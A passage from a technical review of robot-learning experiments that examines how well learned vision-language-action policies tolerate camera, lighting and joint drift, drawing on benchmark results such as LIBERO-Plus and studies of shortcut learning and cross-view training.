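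R doesn't cancel, so an error in its estimate can throw off the direction of every movement by up to the same angle. After the 15-degree move, CamVLA's estimates were wrong by 27 cm in position and 9.4 degrees in orientation. A policy that used that estimate to command absolute positions would have missed by tens of centimetres. The 27 cm error didn't affect CamVLA's small displacements, and the 9.4-degree error shifted the end of a 50 mm movement by at most 8 mm, which CamVLA could correct using the next image.

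The calculation is sound, but it explains less of the improvement than it seems to. CamVLA raised both policies' success rates by about 16 points with the camera in its original position, and that gain accounts for most of its advantage after the camera moved. At 5 degrees, π0 lost 11 points with CamVLA and 10 without it. At 15 degrees, it lost 50 with CamVLA and 47 without it. GR00T lost slightly fewer points with CamVLA at both angles. CamVLA did preserve a larger share of the original success rate (37 percent against 25 for π0 at 15 degrees), but measured in points, success fell at nearly the same rate with and without it.

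The orientation estimates suggest why. They were off by 2.5 degrees at the trained views and by 4.7 degrees after the 5-degree move, about what we would expect if the network had barely detected the move. The 2.5-degree error is also five times the median drift in the camera caps, so this output is unlikely to work as an alarm for drift of that size.

An earlier system also output motions in the camera's frame. *Grounding Actions in Camera Space* (2025) reports a 10 percent gain in success over base-frame outputs when the camera stayed fixed during data collection, and a larger relative gain when it moved. According to Li and colleagues, the system needs the true extrinsics at deployment. Its gain with a fixed camera is consistent with the CamVLA results, where changing the frame made the task easier to learn whether or not the camera later moved.

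### The spacing of training views

In simulation, Li and colleagues trained on six tasks from viewpoints every 15 degrees along a half circle around the robot, then tested at the 5-degree steps in between, so every test view was within 5 degrees of a trained one. π0 averaged 33.2 percent at the untrained views and 36.5 percent at the better of the two neighbouring trained views. In two of the six intervals, the untrained views did slightly better. The average loss of about 3 points is much smaller than the loss at 5 degrees on the real arm, although the tasks and images differed.

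Wider spacing hurt every version, including one that received the true hand-eye transform instead of an estimate:

| Spacing of training views | π0 | CamVLA | CamVLA with the true transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 33.2% | 51.4% | 52.3% |
| 30° | 25.5% | 34.0% | 40.0% |
| 45° | 16.8% | 21.2% | 26.3% |

The last column matters to the case for explicit parameters because success still halved as the views became sparser, even though the camera's pose was explicit and exactly right. Li and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar images were the main cause and that errors in the estimated transform contributed less. A modular pipeline with a learned object detector could have the same problem even after a technician corrects its extrinsics.

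Training from many views may also lower success at the original view. Li and colleagues report that π0 trained from a single simulated view succeeded about 65.3 percent of the time at that view and 6.3 percent after a 15-degree rotation. The version trained from many views succeeded 42.0 percent of the time at the better of the 0- and 15-degree views. Li and colleagues do not say whether the 65.3 and 42.0 percent figures share the same tasks, number of demonstrations or length of training, so the 23-point gap could come from any of these. A fairer comparison would train both versions on the same tasks for the same number of steps and test them at the original view. If training from many views does lower success there, a robot with a rigid mount would perform worse from the first day in exchange for protection it might never need.

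### From five degrees to half a degree

The real-arm tests did not cover camera angles between the trained view and 5 degrees away from it, where most slow drift would fall. π0 lost 2.0 points per degree over the first five degrees, 2.8 over the next five and 4.7 over the last five. If the loss per degree keeps shrinking closer to the trained view, π0 would lose less than one point at half a degree.

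Counting successes is a poor way to confirm this. At these success rates, an experimenter would need about 37,000 attempts at each camera position to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of one percentage point, and Li and colleagues made 300. Measuring how far the gripper is from the object when it closes would take far fewer attempts, because a shift of a few millimetres can show up in the average of a few dozen grasps even when all of them succeed.

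The rotation in these experiments also isn't equivalent, degree for degree, to the tilt of a sagging bracket. Swinging a camera 5 degrees around a base one metre away moves it 87 mm sideways, so it sees each object from a slightly different side. A sagging bracket tilts the camera roughly in place, which shifts the whole image but keeps the same sides of the objects in view.

The results at large rotations show that π0 could partly compensate for a moved camera. If a camera swung 10 degrees around the base and a system kept using the old extrinsics, it would place every object 10 degrees around the base from its true position, an error of 87 mm for an object half a metre from the base. An open-loop pipeline could hardly pick up a cup with that error, and neither could a policy that had simply memorised where each pixel lies for each camera. Yet π0 completed the cup task in 56.7 percent of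 attempts at 10 degrees, compared with 68.3 percent at the trained view. It must have steered partly by the visible gap between gripper and cup, or worked out from the image that the camera had moved. This compensation was limited, as success fell to 23.3 percent at 15 degrees.

Two features of the set-up probably made the policies look more fragile than they need be. Li and colleagues left out wrist cameras, so that the policy couldn't fall back on a view that the experiment hadn't disturbed. They also had the real arm carry out 20 steps at 10 steps per second before using a new image, so it moved open loop for two seconds at a time. (In simulation the policy got a new image every quarter of a second, which may help explain the gentler losses there.)

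A separate simulation tested small errors in orientation. Li and colleagues gave CamVLA the true transform and added a rotation error about a random axis. Success fell from 64.0 percent without error to 63.3 percent at 1 degree and 58.7 percent at 5 degrees. Even at 12 degrees, it roughly matched ordinary π0. Unlike drift, however, the error changed each time the policy planned, to imitate fluctuations in the network's own estimates, and such errors partly cancel. Uncorrected, ten movements of 20 mm, each 5 degrees off in the same direction, put the gripper 17 mm to one side. With a random direction each time, the offset is typically about 5 mm. Feedback should correct much of a constant error such as drift too, but this test can't show how much.

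### Reading the camera's position from the table

A policy can infer where its camera is if the image contains cues to the camera's position. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, built six simulated tasks, each with two versions, to find out which cues policies use. In the fixed version, the robot always stood at the same place on the table, and the table at the same place on the floor. In the randomized version, the robot and the table changed position and orientation between episodes. The cameras ranged over 180 degrees around the scene in both versions, and there was no wrist camera.

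Jiang and colleagues trained ACT, an imitation-learning policy that predicts chunks of actions, on fixed and randomized versions of six tasks. It did worse on the randomized version of every task. The edge of the table or the pattern of the floor shows where the camera is relative to the robot only in the fixed version. They conclude that the policy was inferring the camera's pose from this static background, a shortcut that fails once the robot or the table moves.

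The shortcut is useful when only the camera drifts. If the camera's bracket sags, the table edge shifts in the image but the real table stays where it was relative to the robot, so the edge still indicates the camera's true pose. The edge misleads the policy if the table creeps across the floor, and it disappears if someone covers it with a mat. But a network can learn to use the edge only if the camera moved during training, because with one rigidly mounted camera the edge is at the same pixels in every demonstration.

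Jiang and colleagues then gave policies the camera's pose as an input. For each pixel, they calculated the line of sight and described it with six numbers, three for its direction d and three for the vector product c × d, where c is the camera's position. The network received these numbers alongside the image. The table shows average success over the six tasks for ACT, Diffusion Policy (which generates actions by gradually removing noise) and SmolVLA (a small VLA).

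| Policy | Without the camera's pose | With the camera's pose |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 25.4% | 35.3% |
| Diffusion Policy | 17.3% | 27.9% |
| SmolVLA | 31.3% | 43.1% |

The gain varied by task. For ACT it was 27 points when lifting a block and 1 point when rolling a ball. Policies also did best when they output small displacements of the gripper and noticeably worse when they output absolute positions, as expected from the cancellation of τ. Jiang and colleagues also tested two policies on a real UR5 arm, with green cloth hiding the background. Providing the camera's pose improved both policies on all three tasks, though each result is based on only 21 attempts.

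Jeong, Chun and Kim (2026) got worse results with the method when they used it as a baseline for their own in *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions*. At simulated views not used in training, the policy given the camera's pose lifted a block in 46 percent of attempts, compared with 77 percent for a plain policy. It also did worse at the trained views, with 72 percent against 97, so it seems to have learned the task itself less well in their set-up.

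When a policy is given the camera pose, the pose is no longer a hidden assumption but a calibration parameter again, and someone has to keep it correct. Jiang and colleagues located their real cameras with printed markers. They did not test what happens when the stored pose is out of date, though they warn that errors in the estimated pose can compound with errors in control. A newer policy, presented in *VersaCamVLA* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026), accepts varying numbers of cameras in new positions, but it also needs calibrated poses for all of them.

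### Smaller shifts and wrist cameras

Li, Han and colleagues, a different group from the one behind CamVLA, tested smaller displacements in *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). They ran π0.5, the successor to π0, in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. They moved the external camera but left the policy's wrist camera undisturbed. The public release of π0.5 succeeded in 96.0 percent of attempts with the external camera in place. Its success rate did not fall with shifts of up to 2 cm and 3 degrees per axis, or with shifts of up to 5 cm and 5 degrees. With shifts of up to 10 cm and 10 degrees, it fell to 82.5 percent.

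The group credits the wrist camera and the released version's training on randomly cropped and rotated images. A copy trained without those image changes, on 50 demonstrations per task from one camera position, went from 84.5 percent to 82.0, 83.5 and 67.5 percent over the same three levels. The two smaller shifts had no clear effect on this copy either, which suggests that the wrist camera provides most of the protection. However, with 200 attempts per figure, a loss of several points could go unnoticed.

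Moving the camera hurt performance more on the real arm, a UR5e. When the group moved the tripod holding its external camera, average success over four tasks fell from 92.5 to 60.0 percent, even though the arm also had a wrist camera.

A wrist camera can move in its mount. In *WARP-VLA*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) displaced the wrist camera in the same LIBERO tasks and left the external view unchanged. Half of their test positions included a tilt.

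| Displacement of the wrist camera | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 92.1% |
| 2 cm, with or without a 3° tilt | 90.5% | 86.1% |
| 4 cm, with or without a 6° tilt | 20.9% | 26.1% |
| 6 cm, with or without a 9° tilt | 6.1% | 11.8% |

When the wrist camera was displaced by 2 cm, π0.5's success rate fell by about 5 points, with a margin of about 3 either way. On a harder version of the benchmark, with 10,000 attempts, the same displacement lowered it by 10.5 points. Doubling the displacement eliminated most of its successes. By comparison, moving the external camera by up to 10 cm lowered the success rate by about 14 points. The wrist camera therefore protects a policy against drift elsewhere but makes it depend heavily on one small bracket, which is exposed to every acceleration and knock of the arm.

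When Lee and colleagues used 3D-printed mounts to move the camera on a real arm, average grasp success fell from 78 percent to 36.7 percent across the displaced positions. In the failed grasps, the gripper approached the object but didn't centre it between the fingers. They suggest the policy was reproducing the view it had learned, which brought the object to its usual place in front of the camera but left the fingers off to one side. A classical visual servo that returns to a recorded image makes the same error when its wrist mount sags.

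This could also explain why the curve falls so abruptly. The gripper on their real arm opens to 85 mm. It can close on a 40 mm wide object that is 20 mm off centre, but at 40 mm off centre a finger comes down on the object. If so, tolerance depends as much on the task's clearance as on the network. Half a degree of tilt in a wrist camera 300 mm from the fingertips produces an error of less than 3 mm, which is harmless when picking up a cup but enough to spoil a tight insertion.

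Some learned policies do poorly even at modest camera shifts. On a low-cost real arm, Jeong and colleagues tested a plain policy without large-scale robot pretraining, at new views within 5 degrees and 5 cm of the original camera. It placed a block in a cup in 1 of 30 attempts and put a block in a drawer in none of 20. Their own method succeeded in 63 and 85 percent of attempts, respectively. At least three of the four training views were synthetic images, and the results don't include the plain policy's success at the original view, so some of the failure may not be due to the camera shift. Still, the gap between this policy's results and those of the released π0.5 suggests that no single tolerance figure applies to all learned policies.

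The direction of a camera shift also matters. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a policy trained from three real camera positions and tested at three new ones. The policy succeeded in 20 of 30 attempts with the camera further back, 17 of 30 with it between two trained positions, and 11 of 30 with it higher and looking more steeply down. Adding a training objective that pushes the policy toward the same action from every view helped most at the steepest view, where successes rose to 20 of 30.

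### Constant errors and memorised positions

One of the tests by Li, Han and colleagues comes closer to drift than the noise test on CamVLA. In simulation they moved the robot's base and told the software how far it had moved, but with an error of up to 4 degrees in the rotation. The software sets this correction at the start of an episode, so the error persists instead of being redrawn at every step. With the gripper 0.6 metres from the base, a 4-degree error puts the position reported by proprioception off by about 42 mm. The policy trained in the standard way stayed between 89 and 93 percent. A version trained to expect imperfect corrections lost 6 points at 4 degrees. In these tasks, the policies evidently relied much more on the image than on memorised coordinates.

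The same group's real arm behaved very differently on one task, putting a slice of toast into a toaster. The toaster had stood in the same place in every demonstration. When the researchers moved the table, the objects and the external camera together by 10 cm relative to the arm, the policy reached for the slot's old position in almost every attempt. The external camera's image had barely changed except for the arm, and the network had apparently learned to move to a fixed position instead of using the images to locate the slot.

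This suggests that policies trained on objects that never move are the most vulnerable to drift. A network can memorise the coordinates of a fixed object, but if objects change position between demonstrations, it has to learn to locate them visually, which also gives it some tolerance to drift. Factories bolt fixtures down to make tasks repeatable, so their training data may produce the policies least tolerant of gradual movement in a base or camera.

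Simulators can hide this kind of failure. LIBERO reports the gripper's position in the coordinates of the simulated room, which stay correct when the robot's base moves, but a real arm can measure that position only relative to its own base. The largest base shift lowered the released π0.5's score by 10.5 points with room coordinates and by 22.0 points when Li, Han and colleagues switched to base coordinates.

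Several things drift at once when a robot is in service. The largest camera shift alone lowered the released π0.5's performance by 13.5 points, and the largest base shift alone lowered it by 22.0. Together they lowered it by 35.5, the sum of the two. Drifts that are each small enough to ignore could add up to a noticeable loss, although the experiments on small shifts are too imprecise to show whether their effects add in the same way.

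All these experiments move the camera in a single step, while drift takes months. This makes little difference to how much displacement a policy can tolerate, provided that its weights stay fixed and it carries no memory from one task to the next, because its success then depends on where the camera is now, regardless of how it got there. The gradual pace of drift matters more for whether anyone notices that the camera has moved.

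Comparing the architectures would require giving a modular grasping system the same camera error, by moving the camera without updating the stored extrinsics. Li, Han and colleagues cite a result that gives a rough idea of the outcome. A policy that relies on object masks and explicit extrinsics fell from 98 to 64 percent success when those extrinsics were wrong by 1 cm and 5 degrees. That drop is three times π0's loss from a 5-degree rotation on the Franka arm. The tasks differed, so the ratio means little, but the result shows that storing the camera's pose explicitly gives no protection while the stored value is wrong.

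## Experiments on whether diverse training data buys tolerance

Defenders of learned policies argue that varied training data covers slow drift. Researchers have tested this by pooling data from many robots and varying the training scenes, mostly in simulation.

### Fourteen arms and 800,000 grasps

Levine and colleagues made an early version of the argument in 2016 with their grasping network. The 14 arms differed in lighting, bin position, camera angle and finger wear. The group updated the network four times during data collection, using all the data gathered so far, so the training data also included worn fingers. They concluded that training on such data can achieve "invariance to camera calibration and small variations in the hardware".

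In a test of 100 grasps on unfamiliar objects, their system failed 20 percent of the time. An open-loop version with the same network architecture and training data, plus a known camera calibration, failed 43 percent of the time. A hand-designed system that used depth images and a calibrated camera failed 35 percent of the time, partly because its camera was a metre away and couldn't resolve small, flat objects. More data also helped. When the robot had to empty a bin, a network trained on roughly the first eighth of the attempts failed 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 17.5 percent for one trained on all of them.

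These results are good evidence that feedback and large datasets help, but they don't show that the network tolerates changes in calibration. In the main experiments, nobody moved a camera after training or ran the network on an arm that hadn't contributed data. The group also didn't train a network on the same number of grasps from a single arm, which would have shown whether variety between arms mattered. Even the effect of dataset size is uncertain, because the later attempts had more steps and succeeded far more often.

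The hardware also varied less than the figure of 800,000 attempts might suggest. The attempts came from only 14 arms, so the training data covered about 14 camera positions and 14 histories of wear, however many grasps each arm made. To show tolerance to hardware changes, the group would have needed to test the network on a fifteenth arm.

The system is ten years old and performed a single task, so these results are weak evidence about current policies. But later work on pooled robot data has the same problem, because a dataset can contain a million episodes recorded with very few different cameras or arms.

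### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested newer policies by changing one aspect of a simulated scene at a time. They generated 14,000 variants of the 40 tabletop tasks in LIBERO, removed variants that all or most models solved, and kept 10,030. The variants fall into seven categories:

- **Camera:** the external camera moves up to twice as far away, swings around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turns in place by 2 to 10 degrees.
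- **Start pose:** the arm's joints begin at different angles.
- **Light:** the colour, direction or highlights change, or the shadows disappear.
- **Background:** walls, floors and tabletops get new textures.
- **Image noise:** the images have motion blur, defocus, zoom blur, fog or the distortion of textured glass.
- **Layout:** unfamiliar objects appear, or the target object starts somewhere else.
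- **Language:** a language model rewrites the instruction.

Some of these are closer to slow drift than others. Defocus and fog resemble an ageing or dirty lens, and a change in the colour of the light somewhat resembles an ageing lamp. The start-pose category differs from joint drift because the arm's encoders correctly report its new starting position, whereas a drifting joint offset would make them report the wrong position. In the camera category, only 294 of the 1,599 variants turn the camera in place, as a sagging bracket does.

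Fei and colleagues tested several versions of OpenVLA, an open VLA pretrained on more than 970,000 robot trajectories. OpenVLA-OFT uses the same pretrained network with a different fine-tuning method, outputs several continuous movements at once and adds a wrist camera. The table gives success rates in the five categories most relevant to drift.

| Model | Camera | Start pose | Light | Background | Image noise |
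|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 34.8% | 15.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 31.9% | 88.7% | 93.3% | 75.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 10.4% | 38.7% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 49.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one network for all tasks | 55.6% | 21.7% | 92.7% | 91.0% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT retrained on varied scenes | 92.8% | 30.3% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 89.3% |

Without any changes to the scene, OpenVLA succeeded in 76.5 percent of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 97.1 percent. OpenVLA's pretraining data came from many robots and cameras, yet after fine-tuning on LIBERO's views from a single external camera, it almost never succeeded when that camera was moved. Fine-tuning may have erased the tolerance gained in pretraining, or pretraining may not have provided any.

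Much of OpenVLA-OFT's higher camera score comes from its wrist camera, which LIBERO-Plus leaves in place. Without that camera, the score drops from 56.4 to 10.4 percent. Fei and colleagues also replaced the external camera's image with a black frame and found that three models still completed 43 to 67 percent of tasks. OpenVLA-OFT's 56.4 percent is within that range, so the policy may have relied mostly on the wrist view and made little use of the moved external camera.

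Training one network on all four groups of LIBERO tasks, instead of one network per group, did not change the camera score. The combined data included more tasks and objects, but every demonstration still came from the same camera position.

The retrained version in the last row is the best evidence that varied data helps. Fei and colleagues collected more than 20,000 successful trajectories with new cameras, lights, textures, extra objects, instructions and image noise, then trained OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its camera score was 37.2 points higher than that of the version trained on all tasks in unmodified scenes. The training cameras differed from the test cameras by 5 degrees, so most test views were probably close to a training view. Closely spaced views also helped in the CamVLA simulations.

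The retraining data varied six other aspects of the scene but not the arm's start pose, and this variety evidently did little or nothing to help when the start pose changed. The retrained version scored 30.3 percent in that case, compared with 21.7 percent for the network trained on all tasks and 31.9 percent for the separate networks.

The way Fei and colleagues produced the data helps explain this omission. They replayed LIBERO's recorded movements in the altered scenes and kept the runs that succeeded. Replay works well when the camera or wallpaper changes, because the correct movement stays the same. If the target moves or the arm starts in a different pose, the recorded movement no longer reaches the target. Fei and colleagues left out displaced targets because automatically generated trajectories were unreliable. Low-effort methods of adding variety therefore favour changes in what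 the robot sees over changes in how it has to move.

### Light, surfaces and several changes at once

Most models scored much higher on light and background changes than on camera changes. π0, for instance, scored 13.8 percent on camera changes but 85.0 percent on light and 81.4 percent on background. This supports the view that learned policies can tolerate a fading lamp or a discoloured conveyor belt, even if they fail when the camera moves.

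Fei and colleagues attribute the tolerance to lighting changes largely to the wrist camera, since models without one usually lost the most performance. But the fine-tuning recipe also mattered much. Without a wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT scored 76.8 percent under changed lighting and OpenVLA scored 8.1 percent, although both started from the same pretrained network and saw only the external view. So a robot's tolerance to environmental drift can change greatly without new data from other environments.

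Fei and colleagues also combined changes in pairs. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with each change alone, and s₁₁ the rate with both. They define a "compositionality gap" as a covariance among the successful runs. After simplification, it has the same sign as

s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁

If one change preserves 90 percent of successes and another preserves 80 percent, the gap is zero when both together preserve 72 percent, the product of the two. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each change and each pair of changes. The gap was consistently negative, so pairs of changes did more damage than the product predicts.

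Li, Han and colleagues tested π0.5 with the camera and base shifted together, and the result fits this pattern, though only slightly. The policy kept 63 percent of its successes, while multiplying the fractions it kept under each shift alone gives 66 percent.

### Scores in 2026

Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus overall, though camera changes remain difficult for most of them. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a world-action model, a policy that learns to predict both future video and actions, and compares it with other recent policies.

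| Model | Camera | Start pose | Light | Background | Image noise | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75.4% | 77.5% | 96.9% | 94.6% | 89.7% | 85.7% |
| Cosmos Policy | 75.8% | 63.3% | 96.5% | 88.9% | 92.7% | 82.2% |
| ABot-M0 | 60.4% | 67.9% | 96.2% | 91.6% | 86.4% | 80.5% |
| X-VLA | 23.4% | 89.7% | 88.2% | 96.0% | 62.7% | 71.4% |
| Fast-WAM | 16.4% | 44.5% | 78.2% | 53.7% | 37.7% | 51.5% |
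| ΔWAM | 60.9% | 96.2% | 86.8% | 94.1% | 96.4% | 87.8% |

The reported overall score of 87.8 percent for ΔWAM is doubtful, because weighting its category scores by the number of LIBERO-Plus tasks in each category gives 82.8 percent. The same calculation for π0.5 gives 85.6 percent, almost exactly the published figure, so π0.5 probably has the highest overall score in the table.

Every model in the table except Cosmos Policy and ΔWAM did worse on camera changes than in any other category. X-VLA, for example, scored 89.7 percent on new start poses but 23.4 percent on new camera views.

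The same model's score can depend heavily on who runs the test. *ΔWAM* lists two scores for π0 on camera changes, 13.8 percent from Fei and colleagues and 61.0 percent from a rerun. That gap is larger than most of the gaps between models. *ΔWAM* does not explain it, but it could come from fine-tuning, image processing or other settings.

To know what large-scale pretraining contributes, we would also need to know which models saw altered scenes during fine-tuning. Otherwise, a high score might reflect either broad pretraining or fine-tuning on scenes much like those in the test. *ΔWAM* doesn't give this information for the models it compares. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *RoboSeed* that they trained a version of ABot-M0 on LIBERO and tested it on LIBERO-Plus with no additional training.

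*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* describes fine-tuning π0.5 on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations from one external camera, with the wrist camera masked. The resulting policy succeeded in 91.1 percent of attempts from that camera position but only 16.8 percent of those with camera changes. Pretraining alone therefore can't account for the 75.4 percent, so the wrist camera, image augmentation or altered training scenes must have contributed.

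Turning the camera in place by 2 to 10 degrees did less harm than moving it, but still cut the policy's success rate to 45.7 percent. The smallest of these turns is four times the median drift in the camera caps, so the result doesn't show how much a half-degree turn would lower the success rate.

High simulated scores under changed light may not carry over to other settings either. *ΔWAM* reports that π0.5 fell from 78.4 percent in the original scenes of RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, to 49.6 percent under changed light. When π0.5 controlled a real robot moving cooking ingredients, its average progress score fell from 0.73 under standard conditions to 0.53 under red light and 0.10 under green light. Each real-robot score comes from only three trials, and coloured light is a much harsher change than a slowly fading lamp. Still, it would be unwise to treat the 96.9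 percent in LIBERO-Plus as a measure of tolerance to lighting changes in a factory.

### When pooled data teaches the wrong connection

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that pooling varied datasets can make a policy worse at handling new conditions. Suppose one laboratory places its camera on the left to film a robot picking up cans, and another places its camera on the right to film a robot folding towels. A network trained on both datasets can learn to identify the task from the camera position and ignore the instruction.

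They produced this failure on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0 on two tasks, each with its own object and camera position, then tested it on each task from the other task's camera position. It succeeded in only 20 percent of attempts. Human judges rated its reliance on the shortcut at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means complete reliance.

Their theory describes the shortcut in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. Let u be what determines the correct action, such as the target's position, and v something irrelevant, such as the camera position. Each has an entropy, H(u) or H(v), which measures in bits how varied it is. Xing and colleagues divide the mutual information by the average of the two entropies:

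Ī(u,v) = 2I(u,v) / (H(u) + H(v))

Suppose the data consists of two equally large parts with no tasks and no camera positions in common, and that within each part, tasks and camera positions vary independently. The camera position then reveals which part an example comes from, and nothing more about the task. Choosing between two equal parts is worth one bit, so I(u,v) = 1. Each entropy is also one bit for the choice of part, plus the average entropy within the parts. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the parts, substitution gives

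Ī(u,v) = 4 / (C + 4)

With one camera position and one task per part, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the task can be identified perfectly from the camera position. With four camera positions and four tasks in each part, all equally likely, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, C is 8, and the result falls to one third.

Despite the fall, the camera still gives one full bit of information about the task in both cases. More variety within each part preserves the connection between camera and task but makes it less useful, because knowing which part an example belongs to no longer determines which of four tasks to perform. Whether a network then stops using the shortcut has to be tested experimentally.

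The connection weakens when the parts overlap. Xing and colleagues derive an upper bound on Ī that falls to zero as more of the tasks and camera positions occur in both parts. But including each position in both parts isn't enough. If a position makes up 99 percent of one part and 1 percent of the other, it still predicts which part an example comes from in most cases.

In simulation, Xing and colleagues trained three policies on pairs of small datasets. Each dataset in a pair combined a different range of camera positions with a different set of object positions, and the test swapped these combinations. Widening the camera range within each dataset, or bringing the two ranges closer together, made all three policies rely less on the shortcut of linking camera position to object position. In some conditions, success on the swapped combinations rose from zero. Despite large-scale pretraining,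 π0 still learned the shortcut when fine-tuned on data with such combinations.

More variety in the training data reduced success when the variety depended on the task. Increasing the number of camera positions from 2 to 10, with a separate position for each task, reduced one policy's success on new pairings of task and position to zero. A factory that films every product at its own workstation could create the same problem, because its dataset would contain many camera positions but show each product from only one.

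Large public datasets have some of this structure. Xing and colleagues examined 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes. They converted the first image of each episode into a list of numbers describing its content and compared the lists. The images within each robot dataset were far less varied than those in common computer-vision datasets, and images from different robot datasets formed separate clusters. So combining data from many laboratories does not produce a dataset in which every task occurs under many conditions.

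To break the connection in their real experiment, the group added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both camera positions. Success on the swapped pairings rose from 20 to 75 percent, and the shortcut score fell from 0.6 to zero. Generating the missing camera views with an image model required no further work with the robot but helped less, raising success to 55 percent and lowering the shortcut score to 0.15.

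A newer policy, π0.5, shows a similar weakness in connecting objects and skills. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained it to rotate a carrot and to move a banana backwards. It performed both tasks almost perfectly but failed when asked to rotate the banana. Their own design, which processes the object's location and the requested skill separately, transferred the skill reliably.

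These failures differ from those caused by slow drift, because Xing and colleagues tested new combinations of familiar tasks and cameras, whereas a sagging bracket produces a slightly unfamiliar view of a familiar task. A half-degree sag is unlikely to make a can-picking camera's view resemble that of the camera that filmed the towels. But the study does undermine the assumption that tolerance learned on one task transfers to another. If a policy was trained on cans filmed from only one angle, training on towels filmed from twenty others may not help it when the camera above the cans moves.

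Some of their advice could increase the risk from drift. They recommend varying the factors of interest and fixing those that are unimportant or hard to vary, because a fixed factor can't become falsely associated with a task. This is sensible for a short experiment, but a factor that stayed constant during training, such as a rigid mount or a new joint, may start to change after a year of service, and the policy won't have been trained on that variation.

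### Learning that two views call for one action

Researchers can avoid such connections by showing the network the same moment from different camera positions. *Cross-View Action Consistency* did this in simulation by restoring saved moments from LIBERO demonstrations and rendering each from the original camera position and a new one. Both images came with the same instruction, joint readings and correct action. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 338,575 such pairs, again with the wrist camera masked.

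They then added a training objective that explicitly rewards agreement between the two views. π0.5 generates an action by starting from random numbers and adjusting them step by step. The direction and size of each adjustment is called the velocity. Let v₀ be the velocity the network predicts from the original view, vₚ its prediction from the moved view, and u the correct velocity. Ordinary training minimises the average squared error of the two predictions:

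½(|v₀ − u|² + |vₚ − u|²) = |v̄ − u|² + |δ|²

Here v̄ is the average of the two predictions and δ is half their difference. Ordinary training on two views therefore already penalises disagreement through the term |δ|². With the researchers' settings, the added objective increases the weight on that term to about 2.8, but it leaves the target u unchanged.

| Training data and method | Original camera | Moved cameras |
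|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| LIBERO-Plus camera data | 78.7% | 74.7% |
| Matched pairs | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Matched pairs and agreement objective | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Agreement objective with mismatched pairs | 50.8% | 25.8% |

The researchers argue that varied camera data alone does not make a policy choose the same action from every view, and the 7.4-point gain from the agreement objective supports this. But matched pairs had already raised success with moved cameras by 63 points before the researchers added the objective, so the data accounted for about nine tenths of the total improvement.

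The last row tests whether any pressure toward similar predictions would have helped. In that version, every image kept its correct action, but the agreement objective compared predictions for different moments. Performance collapsed because the objective pushed the network toward similar predictions when the correct movements differed.

The table also bears on whether training on many views harms performance at the original one, which CamVLA's simulations left open. Fine-tuning on the LIBERO-Plus camera data lowered success at the original view from 91.1 to 78.7 percent, while training on matched pairs did not reduce it. All of these policies trained for the same number of steps, so the drop seems to depend on how developers assemble the varied data.

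The moved cameras in these tests came from the same range of positions as the training pairs, so the researchers retrained the policies with parts of that range missing. The agreement objective improved success beyond the trained range when the camera moved sideways around the scene, moved further away or turned in place, but not when it was raised. In both repetitions, policies trained with the camera raised by 8 degrees did worse at 15 degrees with the objective than without it. Training on the narrower range also lowered success at the original view.

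On the real robot, the extra objective helped only at new camera positions, where it raised successes from 48 to 67 of 90 attempts. At the training positions, the policy succeeded in 80 of 90 attempts without it and 79 with it. For a camera that drifts only slightly from a trained position, the objective may therefore matter less than training on several nearby views.

### Which kinds of drift the data covers

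Varied training data protects most reliably against a particular drift when it includes values on both sides of the drifted value, and when those values occur across the robot's tasks. Developers can produce such data for cameras, light and surfaces by rendering new images or by filming with several cameras at once. They can reuse the same demonstration many times because the correct movement doesn't change.

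Joint offsets are harder to cover. They differ from arm to arm, so a dataset pooled from many laboratories must contain some variation in them. But each laboratory's arm usually comes with its own room, cameras and tasks, and this arrangement produces shortcuts. The number of different offsets also depends on the number of arms and how often someone re-zeroes them, not on the number of episodes.

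Researchers don't know how well large datasets cover this variation unless someone records it. Xing and colleagues measured variety in images and instructions and left shortcuts involving proprioception to future work. Fei and colleagues compared LIBERO-Plus with six other benchmarks on the same seven categories, none of which covers false joint readings, backlash or worn gears. To tell whether a dataset covers joint drift, developers would need to know which arm produced each episode, when someone last re-zeroed that arm and how large its offsets were at the time.

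Developers could also create some of this variation artificially. For a policy that outputs small displacements, a joint offset mainly makes the reported gripper position wrong, so they could add a constant error to the joint readings throughout each demonstration and leave the images and movements unchanged. In the closest experiment, a policy that Li, Han and colleagues trained to handle errors in its base position tolerated them no better than their ordinary policy. But the ordinary policy already relied mostly on the image, and such training might help more when a policy depends heavily on its joint readings.

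This method would not work for backlash or friction, which change how the arm responds to a command. A recorded movement that succeeded on a new gearbox may fail on a worn one, so developers need either demonstrations from worn arms or a simulator that varies the physics, as in dynamics randomization.

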